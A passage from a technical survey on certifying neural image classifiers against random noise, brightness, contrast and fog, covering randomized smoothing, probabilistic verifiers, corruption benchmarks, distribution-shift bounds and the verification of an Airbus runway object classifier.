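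However, as in Scher and Trügler's experiments, the search may have missed the nearest errors. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a picture classified as a miniature poodle at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, the attack found an error at 0.024.

A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a straight boundary. In its oldest form, the isoperimetric inequality states that a circle has the shortest edge of all shapes with a given area. The Gaussian form compares all possible error regions that noise hits with the same probability μ. Noisy copies keep the greatest distance from such a region when it is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For any classifier, therefore,

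median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network. The five networks that Ford and colleagues checked were already close to this limit, so their errors can be moved much farther from the noisy copies only by making the errors rarer. A median distance of 0.5 requires an error rate of at most 3 in 10 million.

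The theorem applies to the noisy copies and doesn't limit how far the clean picture is from an error. For example, a classifier could err only when the noise is longer than 5.71. At σ = 0.1, its error rate would be 1% and half of the noisy copies would lie within 0.17 of an error, but the clean picture would have a certificate of radius 5.7. Conversely, a tiny error region right beside the clean picture would restrict the certificate to a very small radius, even though random noise would practically never hit that region.

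The two numbers are linked in typical networks, but neither replaces the other. Ford and colleagues found an exception in a network for handwritten digits that was trained on attacks. It withstood small changes well, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78%, compared with 97% for a normally trained network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

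### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used accuracy in noise to obtain a guarantee. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ and train a network on pictures with noise of that level. This network is the base classifier.
2. To classify a picture, add fresh noise to many copies, run the base classifier on each, and return the most frequent class. This procedure is the smoothed classifier.
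3. To certify the result, use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit, p₁, on its probability. The runner-up's probability, p₂, is then at most 1 − p₁.
4. Calculate the Euclidean radius within which the smoothed classifier cannot change its answer:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58.

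The proof bounds how much a shift of the picture by a distance d can reduce the top class's share of the vote. The base classifier's boundary could have any shape, but the share falls most if the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. The share then falls from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.58 reduces 99% to exactly 50% in this worst case, and a shorter shift leaves the top class with a majority. The radius equals the last distance in the table above. The flat boundary was an approximation for an ordinary network, but it is the worst case here, so the formula gives a guarantee. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from the two probabilities alone.

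The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so someone who installs the base classifier without the vote has no guarantee. The certificate is also statistical, because nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance that a stated radius is too large, so up to about ten wrong certificates would be unsurprising in a test set of 10,000 pictures.

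Sampling also limits the radius R, which cannot exceed about 3.8σ (0.95 at σ = 0.25) even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class. On CIFAR-10, the noise added to the copies has a typical length of 55.4σ, so a certificate of this kind never covers the noise used to produce it.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 picture took 15 seconds on a graphics card. Prediction alone needs far fewer noisy copies than certification, but the smoothed classifier abstains if the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and σ = 0.25. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the classifier with σ = 0.25 was right 67% of the time, and 49% of pictures were both classified correctly and certified to radius 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of pictures were both classified correctly and certified to radius 3. Cohen and colleagues expect larger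 pictures to stay recognizable under more noise, so certified radii could grow with resolution.

For someone worried about a grainy sensor, the probability p₁ may be more useful than the radius because it directly measures how often noise of level σ leaves the base classifier's answer unchanged. In the example, noise 24 times as long as the certified radius has at most a 1% chance of changing that answer.

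### Putting the ball around the noisy picture

A system in use receives the noisy picture, so one can also compute certificates there. The isoperimetric inequality then works in reverse. If at least half of the noisy copies have a certificate of radius R for the original class, errors must be at least that far from the median copy, and it follows that

flip probability ≤ Φ(−R/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the sensor noise. At R = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the limit is Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. The same certificate placed only at the clean picture gives no useful limit at all.

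An engineer could check the condition by sampling. Suppose 70 of 100 random noisy copies have a sufficient certificate. If the true share were no more than half, 70 or more would occur at most 4 times in 100,000. At 15 seconds per certificate, the check takes 25 minutes. To reach the same limit by counting flips, the engineer would need about 10 million smoothed predictions with no flips, and each prediction takes at least 100 runs of the network.

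The limit shrinks quickly as the radius grows, to less than 1 in 10¹⁵ at R = 0.8. But many networks will not have certificates this large at noisy pictures, particularly networks trained only on clean ones. The inequality also requires independent Gaussian noise with the same σ for every value.

### Estimating the flip probability from a thousand copies

Counting flips among random copies needs no certificate, but it becomes slow when flips are rare. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) tried to reduce the number of samples by fitting a curve to the network's scores. For each picture, their method draws 1,000 altered copies and records the highest score that any wrong class receives in each. If a statistical test finds no clear departure from a normal distribution, the method fits one and calculates how often the score would exceed a threshold, which they set at 60%. Otherwise, it rescales the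 scores with a power function and repeats the test. If the rescaled scores also fail, it reports no result.

In one example, the wrong-class scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so roughly 4% of altered copies would be confident mistakes. A wrong answer with a score of 0.55 does not count, because Levy and Katz assume a safety-critical system would warn its operator when the score is low. Their figure is therefore smaller than the flip probability.

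Testing the method on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, with uniform changes of up to 0.04 per value, took 37 minutes. Fewer than 13% of pictures initially had normally distributed scores, but with rescaling the method returned a result for 90%. The average probability of a confident mistake ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats. Among cats, the standard deviation between pictures was 8.8 percentage points, three times the average, so a minority of pictures must account for most of the risk. A developer could require a lower probability for classes where mistakes are more dangerous, such as stop signs.

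The method needs no access to the network's weights and works at any input size, but it is weak in the tail of the fitted curve. Levy and Katz write that the test for normality guarantees a sound result, but 1,000 scores provide little evidence about events rarer than 1 in 1,000. Two curves that agree for probabilities down to 1 in 1,000 can differ greatly at 1 in a billion. The multi-level splitting method of Webb and colleagues does not rely on a fitted curve.

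### Proving a limit on the flip probability

A verifier can also derive such a limit from the network's weights. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the straight lines from a worst-case verifier to build a linear function that never exceeds the margin between the predicted class and another class. A worst-case verifier calculates the minimum of this function. PROVEN instead calculates the probability that the function is positive, which takes almost no extra computing.

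The two-unit network from the opening section shows the difference. At the input (2, 1) and radius 1.25, where the worst-case property is false, the lines give

y ≥ 0.3x₁ + 1.7x₂ − 1.05

throughout the box. If both inputs have independent uniform errors of up to 1.25, the right-hand side is positive with a probability of 79%, so the flip probability is at most 21%. The true value is 10%, since the class changes exactly when x₂ falls below zero.

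PROVEN assumes either zero-mean Gaussian noise or independent errors within known limits. Its linear bounds hold only inside a stated perturbation set, so any probability that noise leaves the set must be added to the failure probability. Weng and colleagues found that the noise size at which the prediction holds with 99.99% probability was larger than the size a worst-case verifier can prove, by up to 79% for small networks and 33% for large ones.

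That gain is small compared with what is possible for a linear classifier. One that weights 3,072 inputs equally could tolerate uniform noise about 26 times as large under the 99.99% criterion as in the worst case, because random errors mostly cancel. In a deep network, widening the box makes the bounding lines looser, which probably removes most of this advantage.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) tightens the lines by branch-and-bound on the ReLU units and adds up the probability limits for the separate cases. In the two-unit example, a single split recovers the exact 10%. Wang and Tsiotras asked whether the prediction holds with at least 95% probability. The table shows the share of 30 CIFAR-10 pictures for which each method could answer yes or no within two minutes, taking the better of the two versions of BaB-prob.

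| Network | PROVEN | Splitting the input range | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 layers of 256 units | 97% | 77% | 100% |
| Fully connected, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| Convolutional, 2 layers of 16 channels | 87% | 27% | 100% |
| Convolutional, 4 layers of 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% |

These are strong results for 3,072 inputs, but the noise was extremely faint. Wang and Tsiotras scaled it so that 99.7% of it fell in a ball of radius 0.01. If the noise is equally strong in every pixel value and those values run from 0 to 1, then σ = 0.00017, less than a twentieth of one brightness step. They also considered only one randomly chosen wrong class per picture.

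They estimated the probability of each case by sampling, so the answers are statistical, nearly always with a confidence above 99.99%. For a 95% threshold, 180 random copies without a flip are enough to reach that confidence. The method would offer more than plain sampling if it calculated these probabilities exactly, or if the threshold were much closer to 100%.

For networks with few inputs, it is more efficient to split the input range. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide it into boxes and use a worst-case verifier to prove boxes entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The probability of each box under Gaussian noise is easy to calculate. The total for the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. The program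 samples points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, cuts the boxes there, and works next on the undecided box with the highest probability.

For nine of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, Li and colleagues calculated guaranteed ranges for the probability that the network avoids wrongly advising "clear of conflict". The ranges were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide (98.5% to 100% for one network) and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the ranges were 8 to 65 points wide. They acknowledge that the number of boxes can still become unmanageable as inputs are added, so the method is far from handling even a small photograph.

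For networks that predict a number, *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) gives guaranteed limits on the whole distribution of the output, which would provide a guaranteed range for how often an estimate exceeds any chosen value. It too leaves larger networks to future work.

### Millions of decisions

Weng and colleagues argue that worst-case certificates can be too conservative when something is known about the noise. Aviation authorities accept that jet engines occasionally fail and ask how often, and Levy and Katz want to treat a network's mistakes under random disturbances the same way. They argue that an aircraft fleet is more likely to encounter scratched lenses and disrupted signals than specially crafted images.

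The objection to relying on probabilities is that widely used systems make so many decisions that rare errors happen regularly. A network that processes 30 camera pictures a second makes 108,000 predictions an hour. With a flip probability of one in a million, a prediction changes about every nine hours. Levy and Katz cite aviation guidance that the most serious failures should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. If each flip caused such a failure, the flip probability would have to be below 10⁻¹⁴ per picture, and confirming that by plain sampling would take about 300 trillion runs.

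One wrong prediction will rarely cause a crash, because a system can compare successive pictures and outvote isolated errors. Comparing pictures does not help against a scratch on the lens, which can produce the same error in every picture. The acceptable flip probability therefore depends on how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

Image classifiers are far from meeting such requirements. At the rate that Levy and Katz estimated for cats, a classifier running on a camera feed would make about 3,100 confident mistakes an hour. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of σ = 0.15. When tested with the same noise, it classified 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 77.5% of new ones.

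The objection is sound, but it does not justify relying on a certificate at the clean picture, because the ball contains almost none of the noise, rare or common. Instead, it is a reason to prove that the probability of a flip is very small. Certificates at noisy pictures could do this for Gaussian noise, but a limit such as 1 in 10¹⁵ holds only if the noise model is accurate. A transmission fault that corrupts one picture in a billion would make that limit irrelevant.

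Much smaller departures from the noise model can matter too. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network that had been trained with noise. Its accuracy was 57% on pictures with severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% on a published version of the same test that stored the noisy pictures as JPEG files. The two versions are hard for a person to tell apart, but after JPEG compression the errors in neighbouring pixels are no longer independent. An assessor who wants the flip probability for a real camera should therefore measure the noise in the files that the network receives.

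## Fog, blur and changed lighting: what certificates are worth on shifted images

Changes in light or weather move a picture much farther than most certificates reach. Adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture makes it slightly paler and moves it 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 in Euclidean distance, while certified radii are usually below 1. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves it equally far. Measured by the largest change to any single value, the shift is about 25 brightness steps, compared with radii of 2 and 8 steps for the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 competition.

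Brightening can do more harm than noise of the same length, because the noise moves the image only about 0.1 in any one direction, while brightening moves it the full 5.54 in a single direction. If the class boundary is straight and 0.23 away, brightening crosses it even at an angle of only 2.4 degrees to the boundary. A network's accuracy on noisy images is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy under changed lighting. In *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021), an attacker who tried random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

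A system can also compute a certificate at the foggy picture itself. But if the network classifies a truck in fog as a ship, the certificate proves only that it also classifies the neighbouring pictures as ships. Finding out how often the certified class is right in fog requires testing the network on labelled foggy pictures.

### Certified radii on corrupted pictures

In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10-C. This test set, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 corruptions, including simulated weather, to the CIFAR-10 test pictures at five levels of severity. They compared three ways to train the base network: with noisy pictures, as Cohen and colleagues did; with attacks on noisy pictures (SmoothAdv); and with an extra training term that rewards large certified radii (MACER).

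Their measure was the average certified radius,

(1/N) × Σ (radius at picture i, or 0 if the class is wrong),

where N is the number of test pictures. They sorted the corruptions by spatial frequency. A Fourier transform writes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves are broad bands of light and dark, and high-frequency waves alternate from one pixel to the next.

| Frequency | Corruptions |
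|---|---|
| High | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise; pixelation; JPEG compression |
| Middle | Defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur; elastic distortion |
| Low | Brightness, fog, frost, snow, contrast |

All three methods did worst on the low-frequency group. The average certified radius fell by up to 54.0% from clean pictures to the most severe corruptions. The paper's introduction gives a range of 35% to 75% for low-frequency corruptions, perhaps because it refers to single corruptions instead of groups. Sun, Mehra and colleagues found the same weakness in a network certified with interval bounds, so smoothing is not the only cause. Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network to the pictures it receives, did not help.

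To check that the result did not depend on this one test set, they added a single wave pattern to every clean picture and recalculated the average radius, once for each frequency. All the waves had the same Euclidean length. At low and middle frequencies, the average radius was below 0.3 for every training method they used. At high frequencies it was much larger, so the length of a change does not determine how much it reduces the radius.

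### Were the pictures simply too hard?

Sun, Mehra and colleagues argue that they were not, because networks trained for accuracy on corrupted pictures did well on all three groups at every severity. Earlier results from Ford and colleagues support this argument. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted pictures, averaged over the five severities except in the last two columns.

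| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | Most severe fog | Most severe contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 85.7% |
| On attacks | 80.9% | 82.8% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 44.2% | 55.3% |
| On noise up to σ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 71.5% | 58.9% | 38.0% | 19.4% |
| On noise up to σ = 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 51.8% | 41.5% | 24.0% | 18.0% |

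The ordinary network classifies foggy and low-contrast images well. Training on attacks makes it much less accurate on both, and training on strong noise lowers its accuracy on them to near the 10% expected from guessing. These losses don't show in the average over all corruptions, because training on attacks or mild noise raises that average. Randomized smoothing commonly uses noise levels between 0.25 and 1, so its base networks need training on strong noise, which reduced accuracy the most here.

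The likely reason is that noise and pictures have different spectra. In natural pictures, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a pattern with 16 cycles across the picture has about 1/256 of the power of a pattern with one cycle. Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency, so it hides fine detail but barely affects broad patterns. A network trained on noisy pictures therefore learns to rely on the broad patterns, which fog and low contrast alter. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) cites other studies in which networks trained on altered pictures also relied too heavily on broad patterns.

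However, a network can classify faded pictures accurately and still have smaller certified radii on them. Suppose it restores each picture's contrast before classifying it. If contrast has dropped by half, restoring it doubles every difference between pixels, including any disturbance added after the fading. A radius of 0.5 for the restored picture is then only 0.25 for the faded one, although the network recognizes both equally well. So part of the 54% may come from the way the radius is defined, at least for contrast and fog. This does not affect the accuracy figures in the table, which also fall steeply.

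### Training on all frequencies

The remedy that Sun, Mehra and colleagues propose, FourierMix, alters the training pictures at every frequency:

1. Take the Fourier transform of a training picture and multiply the strength of each wave by a random factor around 1.
2. Shift the position of each wave by a small random amount with a fixed limit, because the positions carry most of what makes a picture recognizable.
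3. Transform back, and mix the result with rotated, stretched or shifted versions of the picture.
4. Add Gaussian noise, as in ordinary training for smoothing.

Each training step uses three versions of a picture, the original and two altered ones, with two noisy copies of each. An extra term in the training objective penalizes the network if its predictions differ between copies of the same version or between versions.

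Networks trained with FourierMix had larger average certified radii on corrupted pictures than networks trained with earlier augmentation methods. Sun, Mehra and colleagues also found that existing corruption benchmarks give more weight to some frequencies, so a method that leads on one can fail on another. They built a new benchmark that covers the whole frequency range, and FourierMix did best on it too. This second result is weaker evidence because the training and the benchmark are based on the same idea. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and random changes to a picture's frequency components do not reproduce this.

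FourierMix makes a correct answer in fog more likely, but the certificate still covers only a small ball around the foggy picture. To cover the change itself, Li, Rimanic and colleagues smooth over the amount of change instead of the pixels. For brightness, the classifier votes over copies with random brightness offsets. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.1 and 99% of the copies get the same class, the radius formula guarantees that class for every offset up to 0.23. That is a Euclidean distance of 12.9, far beyond any ordinary certificate, but the guarantee covers only uniform brightness changes. The method requires a formula that describes the change with few parameters. *GSmooth* (2022) extends the idea to harder cases such as zoomed blur, and its classifier was also more accurate on most of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions in its tests.

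### What the average radius hides

The average certified radius can fall from 0.5 to 0.25 because every picture keeps its class but has half the radius, which leaves accuracy unchanged. It can also fall that far because half the pictures are now misclassified while the rest are unaffected, and such a system is useless for most purposes.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that training methods can raise the average radius by increasing it on easy pictures and neglecting hard ones. This is possible because a picture's radius grows very fast as the top class's share of the vote approaches 100%. Raising that share from 99% to 99.9% adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 76%. The paper's CIFAR-10 results for the three methods above, at σ = 1, show the effect. The last four columns give the share of clean pictures that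 each classifier gets right with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 18.4% |
| MACER | 0.760 | 39.5% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 18.6% |

MACER has a 42% larger average radius than training on noise alone, yet it gets 12 percentage points fewer pictures right.

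In the extreme case, a classifier gives every picture the same class. Noise never changes its answer, so its radii are limited only by the number of noisy copies. With 100,000 copies and ten equally common classes, it would be right 10% of the time and still have an average radius of 0.38 at σ = 1. A network that put every foggy picture into one class would look moderately robust by this measure.

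Sun, Mao and colleagues recommend reporting how the top class's share of the vote is distributed over the test pictures. For foggy pictures, this would separate those the network gets wrong from those it gets right by a narrow margin, a distinction that can't be recovered from a 54% fall in the average.

### Newer results on corruption benchmarks

The clearest results since then concern networks that are trained on attacks and have no certificates. Researchers had disagreed about whether such training helps against everyday corruptions. *On The Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) found that it does if the developer chooses the attack size well.

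*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 74.0% on CIFAR-10-C for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, trained with the paper's own method of attack training. This is a relative drop of 10.4% from the network's accuracy on clean images, which must therefore be about 82.5%. The ordinary network of Ford and colleagues had a larger relative drop of about 20%, but from a higher start, falling from 95% to 76.3%. The two averages cover slightly different corruptions, so the small gap between them means little. But the attack-trained network's smaller relative loss clearly does not make it more accurate on corrupted images. On a harder set, with small versions of ImageNet pictures, its accuracy fell by more than half, to 25.7%.

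The lower starting accuracy is typical. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared attack-trained CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that the attack-trained networks were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on clean pictures.

Training on the expected weather is more direct. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) tested this on traffic signs, using a model that adds snow or rain to the training pictures. This improved both accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. Training on severe simulated weather helped most in severe test conditions, while training on milder weather gave better calibration and better results in mild conditions. A developer therefore has to know roughly what weather to expect. The study covers one dataset and two kinds of weather, and includes no proofs.

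### Bounding the error on shifted data

Another type of guarantee applies to the whole new distribution instead of single pictures. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, state it as

average loss on new data ≤ average loss on old data + L × ρ.

The loss measures how bad a prediction is, from 0 to 1. The sensitivity L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance between inputs, and verifiers can calculate an upper limit on it. The distance between the distributions, ρ, is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the old inputs must move to turn into the new ones. If every picture becomes brighter by 0.1, ρ is 5.54. No other pairing of old and new pictures gives a smaller average distance, because the average picture also moves by 5.54.

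The theorem assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same ("covariate shift") and that ρ is a valid limit on the distance. It also requires a loss that changes gradually with the network's output, and a proven limit on how fast that output changes with the input. The error rate can't serve as the loss because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the class boundary. One can instead use a loss that is 1 whenever the network picks the wrong class and falls gradually to 0 as the correct class gains a clear lead. This loss is never below the error rate, so an upper limit on the loss is also an upper limit on the error rate.

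Suppose this loss averages 5% on the old pictures, and the new ones are brighter by 0.1.

| Sensitivity L | Limit on the new loss |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.6% |
| 0.01 | 10.5% |
| 0.05 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.18 | more than 100% |

At a sensitivity of 0.18, the bound is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 100%. Ordinary networks have far higher sensitivities. If a network has zero loss on an image but misclassifies a version of it at distance 0.23, its loss rises from 0 to 1 over that distance, so its sensitivity L is at least 4.3.

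By the same reasoning, the bound is informative only when L × ρ is below 1, which requires every picture with zero loss to be farther than ρ from the nearest error. The network therefore needs certificates large enough to contain the average shift, and it does not have them for brightness or fog. The bound is better suited to models with a few inputs and small shifts. Gokavarapu and colleagues work through a linear model with one input and weight w, for which the extra term is ρ × |w|. If the input drifts by 0.02 and the weight is 3, the loss rises by at most 0.06.

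### When the labels change

Gokavarapu and colleagues give an example in which a small shift causes a large change in error. All the old labels are 0 and the predictor always answers 0, so it makes no errors. The inputs then move by a tiny amount, all the labels become 1, and the error rate goes from 0 to 100%. The error rises because the example violates the assumption about labels, which they say was deliberate. A predictor that always gives the same answer has no sensitivity to its inputs, though they present this as a case of uncontrolled sensitivity. Similarly, if the airport at Graz redefined poor visibility from below 10 km to below 1 km, many labels would change while the weather data stayed the same.

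High sensitivity can cause the same jump without any change in the labels. If the correct label is always 0 and the predictor outputs 1 for inputs above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, moving all inputs from 0.499 to 0.501 raises the error rate from 0 to 100%.

The theorem's assumption about labels is also too weak. The proof compares the loss at two inputs as if both had the same label, which covariate shift does not guarantee. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the right answer is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above. A predictor that always answers 0 is wrong half the time. If new inputs come only from the upper half, the rule for the labels is unchanged and the predictor's sensitivity is still zero, so the bound on the error rate is still 50%, even though the true rate is now 100%.

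The bound holds if each new input is an altered version of an old one with the same label, and ρ is the average distance between the two. Brightened or artificially fogged test pictures meet this condition. Photographs taken on another day do not come in such pairs, and the Wasserstein distance between the two unlabelled collections may be too small a value for ρ, because it can match a foggy truck with a clear ship.

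### Knowing the distance in advance

The theorem lets the developer either choose ρ as a design limit or estimate it from data. Estimating it requires pictures from the new conditions, which are often missing before deployment. Even with them, the estimate is poor when each picture has thousands of values. If all 3,072 values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, any two pictures would be about 19.6 apart. The estimated distance between two sets of pictures from the same distribution would be almost as large, although the true distance is zero. Real pictures have more structure, which lowers the estimate, but it may still exceed 5.54, the distance produced by a clear change in brightness. Gokavarapu and colleagues list this dependence on the number of features as an open problem.

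If ρ is set as a design limit, the guarantee covers any permitted shift up to ρ, and the operator has to monitor whether conditions stay within it. If the distance between the average old picture and the average new one exceeds ρ, the limit has been violated, because the shift is always at least as large as that distance. A smaller distance doesn't confirm that the shift is within the limit, since a loss of contrast, for example, can move every picture a long way and leave the average picture almost unchanged.

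A developer who has foggy pictures would usually do better to label them than to rely on the bound. A thousand labelled pictures are enough to estimate accuracy in fog to within about 3 percentage points, with no assumption about sensitivity or distance. The bound is attractive mainly for conditions nobody has photographed, but ρ must then be guessed.

### One percentage, many training runs

Even on unshifted pictures, a single figure such as "54% of inputs have a certificate" can mislead. Le and Cao, whose ten digit classifiers differed only in their random seeds, tried several radii:

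| Radius | Mean share of images with a proof | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The mean drops by about 30 points for each 0.001 of radius, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001, or 14%, in the radius the proofs cover. The networks may be more alike than the percentages make them look, because measuring at a fixed radius in the steepest part of the curve exaggerates their differences. The radius at which half of the images have a proof would probably be a steadier measure, and reporting the whole curve would be better still.

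The variation does not affect the proofs for a network already in use, but it matters for comparing training methods. Le and Cao list 11 papers that report improvements of 2 to 10 points in the proved share, all without confidence intervals. If each method were judged by only one network and the spread were 28.9 points, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 40 points. However, Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained to be robust may vary less.

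A developer might train ten networks from different random seeds and keep the one with the most proofs. To see whether its lead would last, Le and Cao split their 100 test images into two halves and compared each network's results. For the digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966, so a lead on one half largely carried over to the other. For images of frost on Mars, it was as low as 0.31 at one radius, which they take as a sign that a seed that does well on some images may not do well on others. But with only 50 images in each half, the choice of images can shift a network's share of proved images by about 7 points, more than the 5.9-point spread between the networks at that radius. With only ten networks, the true correlation could also be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Both halves came from the same test set, so even the strong correlation for digits does not show which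 network would have the most proofs on pictures taken in different light.

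## Airbus's classifier of objects on the runway: noise, brightness and contrast

A uniform change in brightness moves an image a long way in input space, but only along a straight line. A verifier can sometimes prove that the class stays the same along that whole line, even when it cannot prove this for all images within the same distance. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) tried this on an Airbus image classifier in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. The team, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus, wanted to see how well verification could support certifying such a network.

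The classifier recognizes objects that a taxiing aircraft might hit. Its pictures are grey crops of 224 by 224 pixels, taken from videos of 400 flights and shrunk to 32 by 32. The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative", which means no object. It classifies 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures (85.3%) correctly. It is a prototype that Airbus does not plan to install in this form.

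Small pictures keep verification manageable, so *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), which concerns changes in camera position, shrank its runway pictures to 32 by 32 pixels.

### One extra input for brightness or contrast

For noise, the perturbation set is the usual box, in which each of the 1,024 pixels may change by up to ε. A brightness change adds the same number b to every pixel, which a box around the picture cannot represent because it lets each pixel change independently. Elboher and colleagues therefore add a layer in front of the network. This layer takes b as an extra input and adds it to every pixel. The verifier can then use a box again, with the pixels fixed and b between −β and β. If the pixels may also change by up to ε, the same layer covers noise and brightness together.

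A contrast change stretches or compresses the pixel values around a fixed grey level μ:

new pixel = μ + c × (old pixel − μ), with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

The team set μ to 0.2585, the mean pixel value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With c = 0.5, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 0.46. Because c multiplies the pixel and verifiers usually accept only linear steps, either c or the picture must be constant. The team wrote the picture into the weights of the new layer and kept c as the only input. Each picture therefore needs its own network, and the method cannot combine contrast with noise.

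### Fewer queries

Five noise levels and six brightness levels give 30 combinations per picture. The team did not have to check them all, because a proof for one noise level also holds for every lower level, and a counterexample at one level is also a counterexample at every higher level.

The search starts with the highest noise and the lowest brightness change. If the verifier finds a proof, it also holds for all lower noise levels at this brightness change, so the search moves to the next larger brightness change. If it finds a counterexample, that also holds for all larger brightness changes at this noise level, so the search moves to the next lower noise level. Each answer removes a row or a column of the grid, so ten queries are enough if all of them get an answer. In practice the search took about 12 per picture, presumably because a query that runs out of time settles no others, but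 this still saved 59% of the queries. For the nine contrast levels, a binary search saved 62%.

### How many pictures have a proof

Elboher and colleagues used the verifier Marabou, with a limit of 22,500 seconds (just over six hours) per query and 80 hours per picture. The noise and brightness percentages below are out of 1,097 pictures, because they leave out 48 that exceeded the 80-hour limit. The contrast percentages are out of all 1,145 correctly classified pictures.

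| Change allowed | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.05 | 21.4% | 29.6% | 49.0% |
| Noise 0.1 | 1.3% | 75.6% | 23.2% |
| Noise 0.2 | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.7% |
| Brightness 0.1 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Brightness 0.3 | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Brightness 0.5 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Noise 0.05 and brightness 0.4 | 6.3% | 48.6% | 45.1% |
| Contrast 0.1 | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Contrast 0.5 | 73.3% | 26.7% | 0% |
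| Contrast 0.9 | 21.0% | 78.7% | 0.3% |

At noise 0.05, the verifier left almost half of the pictures undecided, so the robust share could be anywhere from 21% to 70%. Brightness queries are much easier because only one number varies. Proofs took an average of 80 seconds at brightness 0.1 and 31 minutes at noise 0.1.

The failures at contrast 0.9 are not clearly defects. At c = 0.1 the picture has only a tenth of its original contrast and is close to uniform grey, so "negative" might be a reasonable answer.

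### Is the network more vulnerable to noise?

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. For brightness, this order was certain in advance, whatever the network. The noise box of size 0.1 contains every brightness shift of up to 0.1, because such a shift is the case in which all pixels change equally. Any image proven safe from the noise is therefore also safe from the shift, so only the size of the gap between noise and brightness is informative.

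The verifier found counterexamples for 29.6% of pictures at noise 0.05, but for only 12.7% at a brightness change ten times as large. Undecided queries therefore do not explain the large gap between the noise and brightness results.

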